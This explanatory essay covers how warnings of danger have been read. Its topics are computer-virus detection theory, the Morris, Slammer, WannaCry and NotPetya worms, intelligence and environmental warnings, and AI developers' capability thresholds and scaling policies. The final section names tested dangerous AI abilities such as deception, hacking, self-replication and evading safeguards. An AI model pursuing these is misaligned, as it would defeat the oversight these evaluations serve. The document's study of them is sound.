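Cohen also asked whether a program could recognise viruses. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, gives a short argument that no program can do so perfectly:

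1. Suppose somebody has a perfect detector, which can examine any program and correctly answer whether it is a virus.
2. Imagine a program that runs this detector on itself and then does the opposite of what the detector predicts.
3. If the answer is "virus", the program infects nothing, so the answer was wrong.
4. If the answer is "not a virus", the program infects others, so the answer was wrong again.
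5. The detector gets this program wrong in both cases, so it was not perfect.

Cohen showed that no detector can catch every virus without ever raising a false alarm. A common summary, that no program can detect every virus, is slightly too strong, because a detector that flagged every program would catch them all, though it would be useless. Cohen pointed out that anyone can write a detector for a particular known virus, and that anyone who knows how a detector works can write a virus to get past it. He suggested accepting some missed viruses and some false alarms, and reporting activity that is rare in normal use.

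The theorem also depends on what counts as a virus. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, objected that Cohen's formal definition would include ordinary tools such as text editors (*A Failure to Learn from the Past*). Evans (2017) sensibly concludes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a problem can be impossible in theory without being hopeless, and that defenders should aim for methods that work well in practice. But a detector built from known viruses can easily miss a new one, so the first victims may get no warning from it.

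### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988 a worm began to spread across the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities and research laboratories. Its author was Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University and the son of the chief scientist at the government's National Computer Security Center. The worm did not destroy any files, but it kept infecting the same machines until many were running too many copies to do anything else.

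Spafford pieced together the chronology from messages and other reports (Eastern time):

- About 5 p.m.: the worm runs on a machine at Cornell.
- 9 p.m.: people at Stanford discover it.
- 2:38 a.m.: Peter Yee at Berkeley posts a message that begins "We are under attack."
- 3:34 a.m.: an anonymous message explains how to stop the worm.
- 5:54 a.m.: Keith Bostic of Berkeley sends out a first, partial fix.
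- 7:19 p.m.: Bostic sends fuller fixes, but they are damaged on the way and many sites do not get them until the next day.

Andy Sudduth at Harvard sent the anonymous message after Morris telephoned him. It was probably the best-informed warning anyone sent that night, but machines and networks were so overloaded that it took well over 24 hours to get through. Spafford's computers were too busy for him to read his mail, which included Bostic's warning. He assumed he had a hardware fault and asked for a restart. Many sites disconnected themselves, which protected them but also cut them off from news of the fixes.

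Even so, by Friday evening, two days after the worm appeared, university experts had removed it from most sites. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, cites experts who thought that with a few changes the worm could have erased files or stayed hidden for weeks. The worm also had no equivalent of the Xerox emergency signal, so even Morris could not stop it.

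### Six thousand machines

Newspapers reported that the worm infected about 6,000 computers, and people still repeat the number. GAO traced it to an estimate that 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected. Somebody then applied that percentage to the whole Internet, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. Nobody was responsible for counting infections, and other estimates vary. A Harvard researcher who asked users across the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000, while Spafford gives 3,000 to 6,000.

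The uncertainty matters less for estimating the worm's speed. If it spread from one machine to 3,000 in twelve hours, the number of infected machines doubled about every 62 minutes. With 1,000 machines the doubling time would be 72 minutes, and with 6,000 it would be 57. The first partial fix came about thirteen hours after the worm's release, too late to prevent most infections but soon enough to help with the clean-up.

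Estimates of the cost varied even more. John McAfee of the Computer Virus Industry Association claimed $96 million, which a Cornell inquiry dismissed as "grossly exaggerated and self-serving". Virus Bulletin, a trade journal, reported in 1990 that most knowledgeable observers accepted Spafford's figure of $200,000. That looks too low, because two government laboratories alone reported losses of $72,500 and $100,000 to GAO, which would leave only $27,500 for all other sites on the Internet combined. The Harvard researcher's range of $100,000 to $10 million is wide enough to be believable, except that its low end is less than the two laboratories' combined losses.

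### Why the networks were open

Cohen had recognized the danger, and the Xerox researchers had at least shown that people needed a way to stop a worm. But most people who ran Internet computers had not taken viruses as a warning about their own machines. Orman (2003) recalls in *The Morris Worm* that viruses were already a serious problem on personal computers, where they spread on floppy disks. Many users of Unix, the main operating system on the Internet, dismissed this as a "hygiene" problem for people who swapped games.

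They reasoned that viruses spread quickly among people who share software, as Cohen had shown, but that most Internet systems shared little of it. Many exchanged only email, which seemed safe. Orman says nobody knew how fast a worm could move between such systems, and few people saw a need to find out.

A more recent sign came in December 1987, when a program disguised as an electronic Christmas card spread by email and brought down IBM's worldwide internal network. Unlike the later Morris worm, it needed people to run it, so a careful user could still believe that the danger came from other people's carelessness.

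The Internet had also outgrown its arrangements for security and oversight. A network database listed about 200 main computers in 1982, when the Xerox paper appeared, and more than 60,000 by early 1989. Each site was still responsible for its own security and often left it to a researcher who looked after the computers part-time. No organisation was in charge of the whole network. An official at the Defense Department's research agency told GAO that this had given the Internet the flexibility to grow.

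Keeping the network open was a reasonable choice. GAO reports an estimate of about $50 million in federal funding for the Internet, and universities had invested hundreds of millions more. Even a worm that did $10 million in damage would not have justified giving up much of what that money had bought. Spafford thought the worm should be taken seriously, but he also argued that openness had helped people defeat it, because experts across the country could exchange copies and fixes. The stronger criticism is that nobody had prepared for trouble on an open network, and users who found the worm did not know whom to tell.

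### A response centre and a conviction

The Defense Department's research agency soon set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, the first centre of its kind. GAO dates this to mid-November 1988, but Spafford says it happened only after another break-in, on 29 November, added to the alarm. CERT began with five people and more than 100 specialists on call, but it could only make recommendations. GAO wanted a further body to set security policy for the whole Internet.

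In June 1989 GAO warned that no federal law specifically covered programs like Morris's worm, and that the closest one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, left important terms undefined. A federal court still convicted Morris in January 1990, and higher courts left the verdict in place. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,500 fine. He has never publicly explained why he released the worm.

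Spafford's assessment fifteen years later was bleak. In 1988 new viruses appeared about once a month, but by 2003 companies were reporting more than ten new malicious programs a day. He thought CERT often published warnings weeks or months after informal mailing lists did. Attackers still regularly broke into sites through weaknesses that could have been fixed months earlier. Spafford had wanted better coordination since 1988, so he was inclined to notice its absence, but a worm that struck in January 2003 was evidence for his view.

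### A forecast of very fast worms

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (August 2002) warned in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that worms could become much faster and that one could take over more than 10 million computers. They thought a well-designed worm could reach most vulnerable machines in well under an hour, possibly in less than 15 minutes. They called for an equivalent of the US public-health agency, the Centers for Disease Control, to deal with computer worms and viruses. Messmer (October 2002) reported in *Researchers predict worm that eats the Internet in 15 minutes* that the forecast met some scepticism, though people seldom dismissed it as science fiction.

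Three months later, on Saturday 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer began spreading shortly before 05:30 Greenwich time. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. All three forecasters were on the team that analysed the worm.

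IT World Canada gives the total as at least 75,000. Starting from one machine, sixteen doublings make 65,536, so reaching 75,000 takes slightly more:

log₂ 75,000 ≈ 16.2 doublings

16.2 × 8.5 seconds ≈ 138 seconds, or 2 minutes 18 seconds

The real spread took longer because the worm ran short of new machines to infect and clogged the networks with its own traffic. But the calculation shows that an alarm could have achieved little. If somebody had noticed Slammer when it reached about 1,000 machines, after ten doublings or 85 seconds, only 53 seconds would have remained at the initial rate before it reached 75,000. Nobody can confirm an attack, telephone a colleague and agree on a response in that time. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, the journal version of their study, that human response was ineffective.

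Slammer's infections doubled roughly 400 times as fast as the Morris worm's, too fast for people to prevent them. People could still respond afterwards, because Slammer was fairly easy to remove and carried nothing designed to destroy data.

The forecast was right about speed and, if anything, underestimated it. Slammer infected less than 1% of the 10 million machines in the forecast, so it did not test that number. The forecast gave about five months' notice, which was enough time to install an existing fix but probably not to create a new public agency.

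### Fixes that came first

In July 2002, before Staniford and colleagues presented their forecast, Microsoft fixed the weakness that Slammer later used. Fixes were also available before the WannaCry and NotPetya worms spread in 2017. The same was true on a smaller scale in the weeks after the Morris worm, when intruders broke into several American laboratories through weaknesses that already had fixes.

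| Attack | Fix available | Attack began | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins after the Morris worm | October 1988 | November 1988 | About 1–2 months |
| Slammer | July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 6 months |
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 days |
| NotPetya | 14 March 2017 | 27 June 2017 | 105 days |

The release of a fix is a usable warning sign because it shows that a weakness exists and gives people something to do about it. The fix for Slammer came out six months before the worm did, but once the worm was loose, the lead time was about two minutes. An organisation that took 90 days to test and install each fix after its release would have finished 31 days after WannaCry struck and 15 days before NotPetya.

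Patching only some of the machines would not have made an alarm much more useful. If half the machines vulnerable to Slammer had been patched, each infected machine would have found new ones about half as often, and the doubling time would have risen to 17 seconds. At that rate, the worm would still have reached the remaining 37,500 in little more than four minutes, though it would have infected half as many machines.

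Organisations had reasons to delay fixes. System managers told GAO in 1989 that updates could contain new errors, cost money and take time away from research. Some sites did not know who their system managers were. One large manufacturer said that a single fix might require about twelve versions and cost millions of dollars to distribute. Publishing a fix also helps attackers by showing them where to look. GAO described the result as a race between intruders and system managers, and AI models that can find and exploit weaknesses may shorten it.

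Microsoft's fix in March 2017 was followed by a second warning in April, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published stolen attack tools, including one for the weakness Microsoft had fixed. WannaCry followed four weeks later. It locked people's files and demanded payment, reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. A British researcher, partly by luck, found a way to halt most of the spread that same day. Some victims could not have installed Microsoft's free fix in time, because Microsoft did not offer it for Windows XP and other unsupported versions until after the outbreak.

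NotPetya struck 46 days after WannaCry, using the same weakness. By then, anyone responsible for a company's computers had seen on the news what could happen. But NotPetya could also spread from a computer that lacked the security update to others on the same network that had it, so a company could lose nearly all its computers even if it had updated nearly all of them. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. A similar problem occurred on a smaller scale in 1988, when the research company Mitre had fixed many of its computers but not the one the intruders entered.

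Uniform systems make such losses worse. The Morris worm did not infect the computers at Purdue that ran other systems. In Dark Reading's *The Morris Worm Turns 30*, Spafford warned that organisations with only one or two kinds of computer risk an attack spreading through all of them. But variety also forced the manufacturer in 1989 to prepare twelve versions of each fix. A company that standardises its computers can repair them faster, but it has more to lose if it fails to make the repairs.

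## What studies of past warnings have found

Some people correctly read the warning signs in the cases of the atomic bomb, recombinant DNA and computer worms, but these cases are famous and may not be typical. Researchers have studied more generally how people treat warnings and how often the warnings are wrong. Most of them looked at surprise attacks, pollution or old predictions about technology. They learned a good deal about why warnings fail, but their work does not give an overall success rate.

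### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

When Japan attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the United States could already read secret Japanese codes and usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, argued that the useful signals were buried in "noise", her term for a mass of incomplete and often contradictory reports. Her explanation was less sinister than those of other Americans, who blamed negligent officers or suspected a plot by the president.

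History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* summarises the difficulties analysts faced before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Some intelligence pointed to Pearl Harbor as the target, but other reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier signs of an attack had come to nothing, so people were less alert. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

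Filtering out noise in the reports better might have identified the right target, but it would not have changed what the planners believed about Japan. Existing beliefs also misled the American analysts who explained away the Soviet calcium shipments in 1947, because they were sure the Soviet Union lacked uranium.

Wohlstetter's *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965) compared the attack on Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. She remarked that, less than three years later, the mood before the Cuban crisis was already almost as hard to recall as the weeks before Pearl Harbor. That memories fade so quickly is another reason to rely on documents from the time.

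### The price of a more sensitive alarm

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. He blamed the major ones mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. He thought that reorganising the analysts would not fix this, and that the usual remedies were either impractical or created new problems.

One such remedy is worst-case analysis, in which analysts assume the most dangerous reading of the evidence. They will miss fewer attacks but predict more that never come, and their audience may stop listening. Something like this happened in 1973, when the Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May than it did in October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility. He was right in October, but he could no longer win an argument with the intelligence officers. Betts got this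 account from Michael Handel, who had written a study of the war.

Officials can also rely too much on finished analysis or too much on raw reports, and a rule that prevents one of these mistakes makes the other more likely. Before the October war, they disregarded new warning signs that contradicted finished analyses. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, according to a US Senate committee, American decision-makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to refined analysis.

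*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a later paper, mathematically models an analyst's choice between raising the alarm now and waiting for more information. Waiting reduces the risk of a false alarm but leaves less time to respond. The better choice depends partly on how fast the crisis is moving.

Betts also retells a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Each year worried colleagues predicted war and he denied it, and he boasted that he had been wrong only twice. At one denial a year, he was right 46 times out of 48, or 96%, but he missed both world wars. Counting correct forecasts is therefore a bad way to score warnings of rare disasters, because someone who never warns of anything will get a high score.

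### Fourteen hazards that people recognised late

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is the best-known collection of missed warnings. The agency asked experts on 14 hazards to date the early warnings and describe what people did about them. Doctors and scientists reported the first radiation injuries in 1896. The first credible warnings came in 1898 for asbestos and in 1974 for CFCs.

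The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter that draws conclusions from case studies, reports that the gap between warning and effective action was often years or decades and sometimes more than a century. Someone usually had adequate information well before regulators acted decisively, but either it didn't reach the right officials early enough or they discounted it.

Some officials also treated a lack of research as a sign of safety. British scientists identified mad cow disease in 1986, but research on whether cows passed it to their calves began only in 1989, and eventually showed that they did. Nobody ever surveyed how many infected cattle without symptoms were entering the food supply. Throughout this period, the government reassured people by citing a lack of evidence.

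The editors also found something close to a precursor for six hazards, including asbestos, benzene and radiation. These hazards caused obvious short-term injuries before slower and less visible diseases appeared, sometimes many decades before. Mad cow disease and CFCs had no such precursor, so a regulator who waited for short-term injuries would have had no notice of them.

The 2001 cases were all missed warnings. The agency picked well-known hazards, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings* describes them as technologies whose introduction had unwelcome consequences. The experts started from a harm and looked back for the first warning, which they will nearly always find when the harm is famous. The cases are good evidence of how slowly authorities can react, but officials cannot use them to judge how seriously to take the next warning. The editors invited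 industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precautions, but say they received no suitable ones.

The second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, mobile phones, nanotechnology and many other subjects. The editors chose them with advice from members of the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in environmental and occupational health, and others. The authors had already studied their cases extensively, so they knew the evidence well but may also have been inclined to think the hazards deserved more attention. Most of the cases were again misses, although five illustrate the benefits of a quick response, according to the agency's press release, reposted as Pick-upau's *The Cost of Ignoring the Warning Signs*.

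### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The 2013 volume also tackled the missing false alarms. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reviewed 88 cases that other writers had described as overreactions. They drew on an earlier journal article, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk was not there. Only four cases passed:

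| Verdict | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| There was an alarm, but no government regulated | 11 |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, extra corn planted in 1971 as a precaution against a crop disease, and the swine flu vaccination of 1976.

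The swine flu alarm began in January 1976, when a new strain resembling the deadly 1918 virus infected twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, one of whom died. As far as experts knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until a clearer sign came. Others thought distributing and giving the vaccine would then take too long. In 1957, only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before massive outbreaks began.

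President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. About 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of the nerve disease, including six deaths. Swine flu did not return anywhere in the world that winter.

Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong. This seems fair for the original decision, because the response was so slow that waiting for better evidence could have produced a negative margin. The decision to continue looks weaker. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, of whom four developed minor symptoms and two developed none, and an American study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. Six volunteers are very few, but the programme's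 scientists knew of the result and could have reconsidered the option of storing the vaccine.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of such a review but criticized how the researchers carried it out. He objected that they labelled risks as real when nobody had demonstrated harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as causes. With criteria like these, a researcher would find few false alarms even if there were many.

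The Scientific Alliance, a British group hostile to much precautionary regulation, objected in an article on the Cambridge Network to Hansen and Tickner's rule that an alarm counts as false only if a government acted on it. The rule suits a study of regulation, but it does not count the scare about the MMR vaccine as a false alarm, though in the ordinary sense the scare clearly was one. Vaccination rates in Britain fell after a small study suggested a link with autism, which large studies then failed to find. Hansen and Tickner filed the case under alarms without regulation because health agencies had kept recommending the vaccine.

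The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the definition. Four false alarms in 88 cases is 4.5%. If all eleven unregulated alarms were groundless, the total would be 15, or 17%. Leaving out the 32 unsettled cases would raise that rate to 27%. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the whole list so that anyone could reclassify them.

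A harder problem to fix is that the 88 cases are a sample of complaints about overreaction, mostly from a few books, so the 4.5% is only the share of those complaints that held up under a strict test. Hansen and Tickner go further and conclude that false alarms are rare compared with misses. They may be right, but to show it they would have to count both in the same set of warnings.

### Scoring old forecasts

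Researchers can avoid part of this problem by collecting predictions first and checking them afterwards. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, assessed several authors' forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They judged the accuracy "respectably high", though some of their verdicts may have been provisional because they finished about two years before the target date. They wanted such forecasts to be scored regularly, and warned that the scoring would be less useful if every group used its own method.

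For *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, Karnofsky (2022) had a research firm, Arb, examine non-fiction predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In about eight weeks Arb found hundreds of predictions and had contractors score them. In the forum version of the essay, Karnofsky says he wanted people who had thought about something like advances in AI and who were clearly not famous just for having been right. He concluded that their record was neither great nor terrible. The programmer Dan Luu did his own study of past predictions and disagreed. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he found the record of futurists quite bad overall and took this as evidence against present-day attempts to predict the distant future.

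Scorers can reach such different verdicts partly because they choose different forecasters, but how they count near misses can matter as much. Suppose that of 100 predictions, 30 come true, 25 come true in part or at the wrong time, and 45 fail. The hit rate is 30% or 55%, depending on whether the scorer counts the middle group as correct. Scorers should be stricter about timing when they judge warnings. If someone in 1950 predicted a weapon for 1980 and it arrived in 1970, they were right that it would be built, but anyone who planned around their date would have been ten years late.

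These scores also cover predictions of all kinds, and most predictions are not warnings. A writer who is good at foreseeing useful inventions may be no better than anyone else at foreseeing dangerous ones.

### Why no overall rate follows

Every collection of past warnings depends on how people noticed the cases. AI Impacts, for instance, lists twelve warning signs from the history of technology, ten of which were followed by some change in policy. That proportion cannot be applied to warnings in general, because the list covers events that activists used to argue for new policies, and a sign that interested nobody was unlikely to be included.

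Disasters distort the record in the other direction, because investigators look for earlier signs and usually find some that people ignored. Nobody investigates a year without a disaster, and most warnings that came to nothing go unrecorded unless they were expensive. Acting successfully on a warning can also remove the evidence that it was right, as the ozone treaty might have done. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim on a military version, in which an attacker calls off an attack because the other side expects it.

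An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose people raise 200 warnings, of which 40 concern real dangers. They act in time on 20 of these (the hits) and ignore the other 20 (the misses). The remaining 160 are false alarms. People act on 20 of them, at some expense, and soon forget the other 140. Five researchers then study the same history:

| Cases the researcher collects | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Warnings that were right | Real dangers averted |
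|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every warning | 20 | 20 | 160 | 20% | 50% |
| Disasters only | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Only warnings that people acted on | 20 | 0 | 20 | 50% | 100% |
| Everything people remember | 20 | 20 | 20 | 67% | 50% |
| The same, with averted disasters mistaken for false alarms | 0 | 20 | 40 | 33% | 0% |

The share of warnings that were right ranges from 20% to 100%, and the share of real dangers averted ranges from 0% to 100%, even though no researcher miscounted and only the last one misjudged any case. The 2001 *Late lessons* volume resembles the second row, so its readers could easily conclude that warnings are nearly always right and that authorities nearly always ignore them.

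To fill in the first row, someone would have to record every warning when it was made, state what would count as its coming true, and add no warnings in hindsight. Even a complete record might not help much with a new kind of danger, because Hansen and Tickner found that their four false alarms had little in common in when or why people had believed in the risk.

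## How AI developers came to set capability thresholds, 2019–2026

A warning is easier to judge if someone has already written down what would show that the danger has arrived. AI developers began publishing such criteria in 2023. Before that, a company that worried about one of its models had to improvise, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

### GPT-2 and the missing rule

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a passage of text in plausible English. The company released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates had already published their own copy in August, so the delay kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months.

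Many AI researchers complained that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention, or that nobody could check its results without the model. Supporters thought the field needed practice at holding back before it built something truly dangerous, and OpenAI called the decision an experiment. People now often cite the episode as a false alarm. It probably was one for GPT-2, but the worry about cheap, convincing text made more sense for later models, which write far better.

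OpenAI had not said what ability would make a model too dangerous to release, or what evidence would show that a model was safe. When it released the full model, outsiders could not tell whether it had concluded that the danger was small or that withholding the model was pointless because others had copied it.

### Looking for canaries

Cremer and Whittlestone (2020), in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, proposed a way to choose warning signs in advance. They called the signs canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. The method has three steps:

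1. Ask experts from several fields what current AI systems cannot do, and treat each missing ability as a milestone.
2. Bring experts together to draw a map of the milestones. An arrow from one to another means that progress on the first makes the second more likely.
3. Pick the milestones with the most arrows leading out of them. Progress on one of these could unlock many others, so it may announce a period of rapid change.

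They tried part of the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically useful work. They interviewed 25 experts, including nine in machine learning and others in psychology, philosophy and animal cognition, and collected 34 milestones. Two milestones had clearly more outgoing arrows than the rest. One was the ability to form abstract, symbol-like representations, which they thought would help with grammar and mathematics. The other was flexible memory, the ability to store, retrieve and revise knowledge. They reasoned that a system needs this ability to reinterpret old information, keep learning from changing data or plan over long delays.

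Cremer and Whittlestone called these results preliminary and their map one of many possible, mainly because they had drawn it themselves instead of having a group of experts do it. A larger and more varied group would find more milestones but might never agree on the arrows. Machine-learning researchers may overrate their own specialities, while people from other fields may not know what current systems can do. Cremer and Whittlestone also warned that finding the key milestones could help people build the technology sooner, much as the 1939 French paper on neutrons informed both would-be bomb builders and worried governments.

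A longer version, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021), added the harms of language models as a second example and argued that early warnings would give the public time to influence the technology. But the method produces no dates, and its canaries were too abstract to give a clear warning. AI has since made striking advances in mathematics, yet it is hard to say when models acquired symbol-like representations, or whether the advances required them. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested building tests for each canary as a next step.

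### The first written triggers

In *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed a plan centred on tests. They listed nine abilities to look for, including hacking, deception, helping people acquire weapons and spreading to other computers. Developers would test what a model could do and, separately, whether it was inclined to do harm. They would use the results to help decide about training, release, security and what to tell outsiders. Shevlane and colleagues suggested testing weaker models first to get early warning of what stronger ones might do. They warned that tests could miss dangers nobody had thought of and that good results could make people overconfident.

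Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. FAS's *Scaling AI Safely* prefers OpenAI's name, because "responsible scaling" takes it for granted that developers will keep building bigger models. Google DeepMind's first framework appeared in May 2024. These documents combined some or all of the following:

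- **A capability named in advance.** A common example is the ability to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a weapon of mass destruction.
- **An alert threshold below it.** Google DeepMind designs "early warning" tests to flag a model that might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests.
- **A timetable.** Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods, and every three months.
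- **A safety buffer.** Anthropic's tests were supposed to raise the alarm while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of the dangerous level.
- **A promised response.** GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to pause development and release if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level.

Few companies run their most expensive tests on every model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a common sequence in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Testers first compare a new model with an older one they already consider safe. If the new model is clearly stronger, they check whether it can remove a particular obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. If it can, they may simulate a large part of an attack, with and without the model's help, and measure the difference. Developers may also run these tests in parallel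 or in another order.

### How much time a buffer buys

A buffer in computing power gives less time when progress is faster. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At that rate, the number of months needed to grow by a factor *f* is:

months = 12 × ln *f* ÷ ln 9

A sixfold buffer therefore lasts 9.8 months. If progress doubles in speed, a year brings two years' growth, or 9 × 9 = 81 times, and the buffer lasts 4.9 months. In the worst case, a model reaches the alert threshold just after a test. The table shows what would then remain under Anthropic's original timetable and under the longer one it adopted in October 2024, had it kept the buffer:

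| Yearly growth in effective compute | Buffer lasts | Time left, tests at least every 3 months | Time left, tests at least every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 9.8 months | 6.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 81 times | 4.9 months | 1.9 months | 1.1 months |

In the last case, the fourfold rule requires a test after 3.8 months, before the six months are up. Anthropic would have had about five weeks to choose and install safeguards. The calculation also assumes that danger increases smoothly with effective compute and that testers know where the threshold lies.

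### What happened to Anthropic's rule

Anthropic admitted several lapses in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic did not know how to predict it and relied on rough estimates. Anthropic judged that these lapses had not made its models appreciably more dangerous. That may be right, but the missing buffer was a much more important failure than the three-day delay.

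Anthropic then changed the rules, and kept changing them:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Test every six months instead of three | Teams were testing often instead of thoroughly |
| October 2024 | Replace the sixfold buffer with informal estimates | Nobody could say how large a buffer should be |
| October 2024 | Replace preset tests with an argument that a model is far enough from the threshold | Good tests change too quickly to fix in advance |
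| October 2024 | Treat a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as a prompt for more testing, not for stricter safeguards | At the level first chosen, the ability did not justify them |
| March 2025 | Drop the promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Capabilities do not arrive in neat groups |
| February 2026 | Stop promising industry-wide levels of safety regardless of what rivals do | A careful company that stopped alone would leave careless ones in front |

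The last and largest change was a new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The summary of the earlier version (2025) described a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) said the old policy had made it build better safeguards, and it activated a stricter set in May 2025. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but this mostly failed, partly because the company often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold.

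Biology was its main example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the result was ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

Critics objected to Anthropic abandoning its promise to pause. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it explained the change openly. But the change showed anyone relying on the pause as a safeguard that the company could remove it before it was needed.

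### Reporting precursors in graded zones

When a company tests its models privately, only that company learns that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024 Pistillo and Stix proposed telling governments about precursor capabilities well before a model reached a "red line", their term for the dangerous ability itself. They would sort the precursors into zones by how close each was to the red line. In their vault example, skill with tools would be in a zone farther from the red line than locksmithing.

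Pistillo and Stix proposed that developers report a precursor as soon as they found it in their own tests, before releasing the model. The reports would go to national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, which would share them with their counterparts abroad. Security would tighten as a capability moved through the zones, and governments could classify the most sensitive information. They based the proposal on a promise companies had made in 2024 to share more detailed information with trusted bodies.

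Graded reporting would give outsiders some of the notice they now lose when companies publish test results at release. The main difficulty is with the precursors furthest from a dangerous capability, because nearly every new model would have some reportable skill. The institutes could soon have more reports than they could use, like the American analysts before Pearl Harbor. Graded reporting would also require agreement on the order of precursors, which may be hard to reach. Cremer and Whittlestone cite an earlier survey in which experts found many different relationships between AI milestones plausible.

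### What the companies promise in late 2026

Anthropic still listed the July 2026 version of its policy as current at the start of December. In it, the company sets out what it plans to do itself beside what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits itself only to the former. It promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research:

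- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay in a close race with a careless rival, which is when a delay would set Anthropic back most. The company says it can still pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. It has also added duties, including a public risk report every three to six months and, in some cases, outside review. It publishes safety goals and grades its own progress on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal, building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early.

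Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research shows how hard it is to write a precise trigger. One way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the speed of progress and not the productivity of researchers, since twice the work need not bring twice the progress. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if progress stayed steady but would have slowed without AI's help, because the trend might simply continue. It does count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it used that provision in November to declare the threshold met.

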